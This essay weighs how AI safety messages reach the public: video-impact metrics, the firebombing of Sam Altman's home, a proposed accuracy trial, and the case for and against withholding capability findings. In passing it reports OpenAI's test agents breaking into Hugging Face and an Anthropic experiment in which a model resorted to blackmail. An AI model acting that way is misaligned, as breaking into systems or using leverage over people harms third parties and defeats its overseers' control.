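Audience quality is 1 for a person picked at random from humanity, and higher for people with more influence. An audience of only the US president might score a billion. Fidelity measures how well a video conveys an important message, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. Alignment ranges from −1 to 1 and depends on how closely the message matches the one the evaluator wants people to hear.

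For example, Chen and Abramovitch estimate that Miles's channel cost roughly $1 million in total and that people watched it for 31.6 million minutes, assuming they watched a third of each video. They gave his audience a weight of 12. His fidelity is 1 by definition and he received the maximum score for alignment, so his total weight is also 12. The post compares such channels with a 30-second Super Bowl advertisement, which would have cost $8 million and reached 120 million people.

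| | Robert Miles's channel | Super Bowl advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Viewer-minutes | 31.6 million | 60 million |
| Cost | $1 million | $8 million, before production |
| Viewer-minutes per dollar | 31.6 | 7.5 |
| Quality weight | 12 | 3 |
| Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar | 379 | 22.5 |

On viewing time alone, the channel does about four times as well as the advertisement. The weights raise that to 17 times. The weight of 12 came largely from asking about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers. Everyone mentioned Miles first, and three said they worked in the field because of him. But people who already work on AI safety are the ones Miles reached, so the survey couldn't count those he put off or failed to interest.

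The inputs are also unreliable. One creator replied that the post's figure for his short videos was too low by an order of magnitude and should have been 389 rather than 18. Part of the gap came from a dispute over whether months of unpaid work should count as a cost, and Abramovitch did not change his position on that. The creator later gave his longer videos a quality weight of 2.7, compared with 0.2 in the post, although both men were judging the same videos.

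Another objection came from a commenter who thought it would be better for 100 million people to watch a two-minute introduction than for 4 million to watch an hour. The hour scores higher on the metric, with 240 million minutes against 200 million. Abramovitch agreed that later minutes are worth somewhat less than earlier ones but thought the difference too small to matter.

In this example, the result depends heavily on how value grows with viewing time. If value grows with the square root of the time, the two-minute video is worth four and a half times as much as the hour. The hour is worth more only if value grows almost in proportion to viewing time, so that doubling the time adds at least 93% to the value. The metric therefore can't support the post's conclusion that short videos are less cost-effective, because that conclusion follows largely from the choice of unit.

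One YouTuber defended longer videos by saying that advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short clip, and that short-form creators are notorious for being unable to get their followers to buy or join anything. Because advertisers have money at stake, their prices are decent evidence of influence over purchases. But the prices aren't evidence of how much viewers understood, because advertisers have no reason to pay extra for that.

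*Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* proposes counting the actions that videos lead to. The video "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", which was entirely about emailing politicians, produced more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least 2.5 emails per 100 views. A collaboration between ControlAI and the animation channel Rational Animations had about 18 times as many views but led to far fewer emails, according to the post.

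This is rare evidence of what people did rather than what they said they would do. But the two channels have different audiences, so the request may not explain the whole difference. The 2,000 emails show that viewers followed an instruction, and they could have done so whether the argument before it was sound or bad.

Neither formula has a term for truth. A false message that viewers absorb perfectly would score well on fidelity, and also on alignment if the evaluator wanted them to believe it. An evaluator who wanted faster AI development could use the same spreadsheet and give every warning a negative score.

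### Anxiety and violence

Several of these studies found that people came away thinking catastrophe more likely, but that doesn't show they were more anxious. People can be calm about a 20% chance of disaster or lose sleep over a 1% chance. Neither the Harvard survey nor Georgiadis's measured distress, and Wilson's participants reported "concern", which might mean dread or a new interest in regulation. So the claims that AI warnings make people ill and that they are harmless are both mostly untested.

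The claim about violence concerns an attack early on April 10, 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed the rhetoric of "doomers", but Altman, in a post hours after the attack, first pointed to an "incendiary article", a New Yorker investigation in which most of the people interviewed described him as power-hungry and manipulative. Mother Jones' *After the attack on Sam Altman's home, will AI CEO's go on the offensive?* (2026) called the suggested link between the article and the attack unsubstantiated. At that point, police had said nothing publicly about a motive, according to Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses Molotov cocktail attack on his home* (2026). In the same post, Altman called fear and anxiety about AI "justified".

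Later evidence fits Lehane's account better than Altman's. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas. Thubron reports in *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity* that the man was carrying a document that advocated killing the heads of AI companies and had a section on "our impending extinction". A blog in his name had a post called "A Eulogy for Man" and, as The Philadelphia Inquirer noted, had discussed Soares's book.

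He had also posted on PauseAI's public chat server. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction fears* (2026) reports that, according to the group, he sent 34 messages over about two years and had no other involvement. After he wrote that it was "time to actually act", a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned. PauseAI condemned the attack.

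The accused man has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder, though the headlines are written as if his guilt were settled. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears in court* (2026) reports that at a hearing in July, his public defender said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack and was now receiving treatment. No trial had tested her account or the prosecutors' by then, and the judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19.

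If he did it and wrote what people attribute to him, fear of extinction was probably among his reasons. But Lehane's charge requires that a man in the same mental state would have hurt nobody if advocates had spoken more mildly. The charge depends, too, on whether "incendiary" refers to exaggeration and hatred or only to the claim that AI could kill everyone, which some of the people building it also make. We can't answer these questions from one case, particularly if psychosis played a part.

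Experiments can't settle these questions either. Suppose warnings doubled the rate of such attacks from one per 100 million viewers to two. That would be a serious harm, but a study the size of Hoes and Gilardi's would almost certainly include no attackers. PauseAI's own theory, that peaceful ways to protest make lone violence less likely, is just as hard to test, and PauseAI has as much of a stake in it as OpenAI has in Lehane's.

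### A trial that would measure accuracy

Answers in the deepfake experiments could be checked because each video was either real or fake, but the other studies measured only how much people's views changed. The Harvard attendees' mean estimate was 50.5% before the event and rose afterward, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The researchers might be too complacent and the audience right, but the survey can't show whether the event brought anyone closer to the truth.

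A clip can also move people's beliefs in the right direction but so far that their predictions become less accurate. Suppose an AI system succeeds at a task 60% of the time, and a clip raises viewers' estimate from 50% to 90%. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 for a success, 0 for a failure), so lower is better. The viewers' score worsens from 0.25 to 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33.

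A trial of short content could use this score. The researchers would choose 20 tasks, including some that an AI system nearly always completes and others that it usually fails. They would run the system 100 times on each task, film every attempt and keep the results to themselves. Then they would give the footage to three teams, each limited to 30 seconds. A marketing team would cut clips to promote the system, an advocacy group would cut clips to warn about it, and a third team would show one typical attempt with the success rate in the caption.

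The study would randomly assign whose clips each participant saw, and a control group would watch something unrelated. Participants would scroll through the clips in an imitation feed and could skip them. The analysis would include everyone's answers, even those of people who skipped, because counting only viewers would give too much credit to a careful clip that few people watch.

Afterwards, participants would estimate how likely the system was to succeed at the tasks they had seen and at similar ones they hadn't. The unseen tasks matter more because participants could simply copy a number from a caption for the others. If they understood something from the clip, their estimates for unseen tasks should improve too. Participants could also answer some questions about events a few months ahead, like those the Forecasting Research Institute asks AI experts and skilled forecasters every month.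 The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers one such round.

This design gives participants much less to gain from guessing the researchers' aim. Because the system does well at some tasks and badly at others, a participant who tries to please by sounding impressed or alarmed throughout will score poorly. A small payment for accuracy would also help. Researchers can also keep their measures secret until the end, as *Anticipating AI*, a registered trial about beliefs and learning decisions, has done.

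A month later, the same people would answer new questions without seeing the clips again. They would also judge a mix of real and fake videos, to test whether any of the clips had made them suspicious of real videos too, and repeat the standard anxiety questionnaire they had filled in before the trial.

The study would need about 1,570 people in each of its four groups to reliably detect a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. If a fifth of participants dropped out before the second session, the researchers would have to recruit about 7,800 people in total. Wilson paid his 80 online participants roughly $1.57 each. Paying participants four times that rate, to allow for longer sessions, would cost about $49,000, half of what the Future of Life Institute planned to spend on creators every month.

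The trial could test some of the beliefs behind a person's estimate of the chance of human extinction, though not the estimate itself, because nobody knows the correct figure. After a clip about Anthropic's blackmail experiment, for example, researchers could ask viewers whether the executive was a real person and what the model usually did when it had a legitimate alternative.

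## The case for and against holding back

Some people think the public would often be better off seeing nothing about AI, like the control group in such a trial. They want companies to keep certain advances to themselves, or advocates to brief only officials and experts.

Whether holding back is right depends on what is held back, because a good argument for withholding one thing is often a poor argument for withholding another. Suppose a company discovers that its new AI model can break into the software in which hospitals keep patients' records. The company could withhold technical details, such as the prompts or the code, when it announces the result. It could delay the announcement for 90 days, the time security researchers commonly give a software maker to fix a flaw. Or it could avoid mentioning how fast AI is getting better at hacking.

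### Attracting money and competitors

A clip that impresses the public may also impress investors and engineers. If they put more money and effort into the capability, it will arrive sooner, and a creator who meant to warn people about it will have helped bring it about. This is a good reason for silence only if the clip reaches people who can speed up the work, they do more than they would have done anyway, and the lost time matters more than what the audience learned.

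The evidence is mostly anecdotal. Some people who worry about AI suspect that DeepMind and OpenAI might not exist if early writers hadn't spread the idea of superhuman AI by warning about it. *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?* suggests that fear of AI and the race to build it reinforce each other. A reader replied, however, that commercial hype now far outweighs anything safety advocates could add.

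In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a "wild guess" that the benefits of publishing what AI models can do are five to ten times as large as the harm from speeding up progress. He wrote it at the request of the team that later became METR, whose work he had encouraged. He argued that AI developers were already short of chips and trained staff, so a few more enthusiasts would add little. Developers also know their own models well, so published results mostly inform everyone else, including governments.

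Christiano also doubted that a day lost now is lost for good. In 2023, companies had invested little in AI agents, and he thought that if they made the easy improvements early, fewer would be left for later. He guessed that speeding up agents by one day would slow later progress by half a day, and that a day of safety research would be worth about twice as much once AI is powerful. If both guesses are right, the half day gained later makes up for the day lost now. But he considered a later slowdown of anywhere from zero to 0.9 days plausible, and at 0.1 days most of the loss would remain.

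This part of Christiano's case is much weaker now that companies invest heavily in agents. He noted that speeding up a field with heavy investment may not be offset by slower progress later. His point about enthusiasts has held up better, because one more clip matters less when so many people are already racing.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that anyone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10% should demand much stronger evidence before speeding up progress. It rejects the excuse that somebody else would soon have done the same work. That standard is reasonable for someone inventing a better agent, but less so for someone filming an agent that customers can already use.

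The acceleration argument would gain support if investment rose more after a famous clip than after an equally strong result that nobody filmed. It would lose support if rivals usually found the same thing within months anyway. As an example, Christiano says that within two months of GPT-3's release, several people independently discovered that it did better when they got it to reason step by step.

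### Helping people do harm

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of his categories apply to the hospital example. Publishing the code would be a data hazard, because attackers could use it directly. Announcing the result without the code could still be an idea hazard, because attackers would learn that a method exists and is worth looking for. If attackers already knew that AI could hack, a popular clip about hospitals could be an attention hazard, because it would point them to an especially damaging target.

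Leaving out the code therefore makes the clip safer, but some risk remains. Whether to post it depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. Attackers probably gain more until the software maker fixes the flaw. After that, hospitals need to know about the flaw so they can install the fix, so a delay with an end date makes sense. Nobody can issue a fix for the recipe for a lethal virus, so the case for withholding it has no obvious end date.

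Bostrom gives examples such as the atomic bomb but doesn't try to establish how common or serious these harms are. He also warns that clumsy suppression can backfire. *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" memoir by a British intelligence officer, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

Secrecy has also often served the people who keep the secrets. A company that hides a dangerous capability can give the same explanation as one that hides an embarrassing failure. Letting independent testers see the missing details would help distinguish the two cases. METR's predecessor took a middle course in 2023, when it described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude but left out the transcripts and the design of the agents. Christiano thought it should eventually publish much more of these details.

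None of this is a strong reason to hide the trend. A criminal might see a chart of time horizons and decide to try using AI, but he won't learn from it how to attack a hospital.

### Alarms that come to nothing

In 2023, after many prominent scientists and executives had warned that AI could cause human extinction, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum worried that the warnings had succeeded too soon. The contributor feared that if 2028 came without a catastrophe, people would remember the warnings as silly and ignore new ones just as the danger became real. Others replied that AI would keep impressing people, so nobody would see the warnings as a false alarm. One person objected that people who use helpful AI every day may conclude that the "doomers" were wrong.

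Tornado warnings are a useful comparison because most are false alarms. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, put the share at 74% over the previous five years. They surveyed people within a month of severe weather and found that a county's actual false alarm rate helped predict whether people took protective action. Oddly, it didn't predict how many false alarms people thought there had been. They also cite research linking high false alarm rates to 29–40% more deaths and injuries.

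In four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (*Cry Wolf Effect?*, 2019) found no sign that false alarms made people less likely to respond to tornado warnings. The actual false alarm rate didn't predict whether people took protective action, and those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take it.

Experiments, unlike surveys, can control how many false alarms people experience. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* describes one in which participants used forecasts and advice to decide whether to salt roads against ice. Nine extra false alarms moderately reduced their trust in the forecasts and their likelihood of following the advice. In Carnation, a town where a dam's warning siren had repeatedly gone off for no reason, a resident told Nautilus that next time she would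 wait and try to find out whether the alarm was real.

False alarms probably do some damage, at least when there are many. But a warning can be worth heeding even if most warnings are false alarms, because a short wait in a basement is much less harmful than being caught in a tornado. Forecasters who eliminated every false alarm would also miss many real tornadoes.

A speaker whose warning doesn't come true should lose more credibility if she sounded more confident. Suppose an advocate puts the chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years at 10%, and a viewer thinks it equally likely that she is right and that there is no risk. Ten years without a catastrophe are 90% likely if she is right and certain if there is no risk, so after they pass, his confidence in her should fall only from 50% to about 47%. If she had said 90%, it should fall to about 9%. The fear of losing credibility is therefore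 a weak reason to say nothing, though it is a good reason to state the odds and the dates.

Many viewers will still forget that she said 10% and remember only that she said AI might kill everyone. Reviewing old warnings in public could help. In June 2026, hundreds of people in Wellington, New Zealand, evacuated before a dangerous ocean swell that did little damage, and some then asked whether the authorities had overreacted. Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026), in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems*, argue that false alarms generally don't stop people from responding if they understand the basis for the warning, and recommend a public review after each emergency. The UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) also considers openness a remedy for scepticism, but notes that warnings with many false alarms have become less effective over time. An AI advocate could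 post a clip every year comparing her predictions with what happened.

### Turning AI into a party issue

Publicity might also turn AI into a fight between political parties. Once enough voters care, the argument goes, politicians will take sides, voters will follow their own side rather than the evidence, and lasting rules will become harder to pass. Politicians could plausibly take sides even on subjects that don't seem political. Eaves and colleagues describe a New Zealand mayor who refused to declare an emergency before a cyclone in April 2026 and suggested that the country was becoming "woke" about such declarations.

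The head of CeSIA, a French think tank on AI safety, answers in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) that AI policy is already partisan. That is true of the super PACs, which have taken sides, but less so of voters, whose opinions about AI still seem weak. A Dutch commenter replied instead that if both parties ignore the danger now, it would be an improvement for even one to take it seriously. This argument works for a law that one party can pass and the other won't bother to repeal, but it works badly for an international agreement that has to survive several changes of government.

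Researchers could test the argument by measuring the gap between parties before and after bursts of publicity, and by comparing countries with more and less publicity. If the gap didn't widen, there would be little reason to keep quiet. Even if it did, advocates might not prevent it by keeping quiet, because a politician or a paid influencer could widen the gap without them.

The four arguments support different kinds of restraint:

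| Reason for restraint | Withholding a technical detail | Delaying a disclosure | Keeping quiet about the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attracting competitors | Good, if the detail would help them | Good only until rivals find it themselves | Weak, since investors already follow the trend |
| Helping people do harm | Strong | Strong while someone is fixing the flaw | Weak |
| False alarms | Doesn't apply | Good while someone checks a doubtful result | Weak; stating the odds works better |
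| Party politics | Doesn't apply | Weak | Some force, if others also stay quiet |

### What the public has a claim to know

People have a claim to information about what AI can do because they will bear the consequences. A nurse who knows that AI can help criminals shut down a hospital's records system can ask what the backup plan is. An accountant can decide whether to retrain if she knows which parts of her job AI can do. The claim doesn't extend to the code used to attack the hospital, which the nurse doesn't need.

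A delay is harder to justify when people could act on the news. Waiting 90 days to disclose a software flaw does patients little harm if they can do nothing with the news until the maker fixes it. But an accountant deciding whether to pay for a three-year course is worse off for every month that a company withholds its results. Early information can also mislead her if she gives up a good career because of a forecast that turns out wrong, but the company can reduce that risk by telling her how uncertain the forecast is.

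Citizens also need to understand a policy before they can meaningfully consent to it. Suppose a government delays a popular AI product because of test results that only officials have seen. If an opponent calls the delay pointless, voters can't tell who is right, and the government may lose the argument even if the results were alarming.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. After OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum challenged readers to ask five people around them how much they knew about AI's growing capabilities and risks. The contributor argued that AI companies talk far more about what their models can do than about the dangers, and that they discuss the dangers mainly with regulators and business partners in mind, so hardly anyone is preparing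 the public.

Five acquaintances are too few to represent the public, and most people would know little about many important events. The contributor was also announcing a new organisation to do this work. But the argument has merit, because a technical report can disclose everything about an incident and still leave most people unaware that it happened. Someone also has to explain it in a form they will watch.

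If people learn about a danger only when it harms them, and then find out that companies or advocates had known for years, they will reasonably wonder what else they weren't told. Christiano thought much of the risk over the following few years came from the possibility of such surprises. Nobody has measured how much trust people would lose after one, so the argument rests on common sense, as does the fear of crying wolf about AI. Advocates have to weigh these two risks against each other, and stating uncertainty plainly reduces both.

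Silence also leaves the subject to people with something to sell, both in feeds and in government offices. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites Corporate Europe Observatory figures showing that, of the 97 meetings senior European Commission officials held about AI in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

### Telling only officials and experts

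Few officials seem to have had a private briefing, which might offer the benefits of a warning without the publicity. A policy adviser who briefs ministers' staff and senior civil servants in Europe estimated that perhaps 2% of the policymakers he deals with know enough about the danger from advanced AI to have an opinion. Another 10% or so have mostly heard people dismiss it, and the rest, 88%, have never discussed it. He therefore considers the debate about how to frame the message secondary.

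These are one man's impressions, and others who do similar work give different figures. The head of CeSIA estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums don't know that serious people see a big problem. He also searched 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI. "Cyber" appeared in about 34%, "superintelligence" in 15 submissions and "takeover" in one. A word search misses submissions that describe the same danger in other words, but it would have to miss a great many to change the conclusion that few raised it.

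Some officials had heard the argument. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* points out that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction in a September 2023 speech. But one speech doesn't mean that the people who draft and enforce the rules have discussed the argument.

When advocates get a meeting, they can be persuasive. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that one in three of the lawmakers it met publicly supported its campaign, which says AI could cause extinction. Experts had told the group that no lawmaker would sign such a strong statement. Lawmakers who agree to a meeting are probably more open to the idea than those who don't, and the count is ControlAI's own. Alfour (2026), who devised the campaign, concludes in *The Spectre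 haunting the "AI Safety" Community* that most policy organisations worry too much about seeming respectable when their audience simply hasn't heard the argument.

These results support briefing officials, but not briefing only officials. In a private meeting, people who disagree can't reply, and the public can't check what the official heard. Companies can also arrange many more of these meetings than advocates can. An official who is persuaded still has to justify new rules to voters, which will be difficult if nobody has told the voters why the rules are needed.

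### When silence misleads

Most silence isn't manipulation. A researcher who never posts about AI isn't trying to influence anyone, and nobody expects to hear from her. But silence can be manipulative when people rely on someone to speak up.

Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's tests have found something dangerous, and a 90% chance that the company would tell the public if they had. When he hears nothing, his estimate should fall to about 9%. But if the company has secretly decided never to tell, its silence is no evidence either way, and his estimate should have stayed at 50%. If the company is counting on his mistake, it is influencing him in a way he can't easily notice, which is how Susser and colleagues define manipulation. On Noggle's definition, the company is manipulating him if it wants him to believe something it thinks is false.

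A company that withholds some findings can help viewers avoid mistaking its silence for good news by announcing its policy. Saying "We test for dangerous capabilities and don't publish everything we find" takes about four seconds. A company can also announce that it is withholding a technical detail without revealing the detail, and it can usually explain afterwards why it delayed a disclosure. Keeping quiet about the pace of AI progress is harder to do honestly, because anyone who says AI is improving too fast to discuss reveals that it is improving fast.

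Advocates can mislead officials in the same way. The head of CeSIA describes a joint submission that about ten organisations made to an international consultation. Most of them had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI. Their submission referred repeatedly to a "shared understanding of unacceptable risks" but didn't name any, because its writers feared that officials would stop reading. CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own submission, which named the risks.

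He calls the authors thoughtful people who made a defensible bet. Advocates don't have to raise extinction in a first meeting about another useful rule. But officials who read a document about unacceptable risks will expect it to include the one its authors fear most, and if they later learn that it was left out, they may doubt the next submission. He admits that CeSIA also removed the risks page from its own website to look more institutional, which he now considers a mistake.
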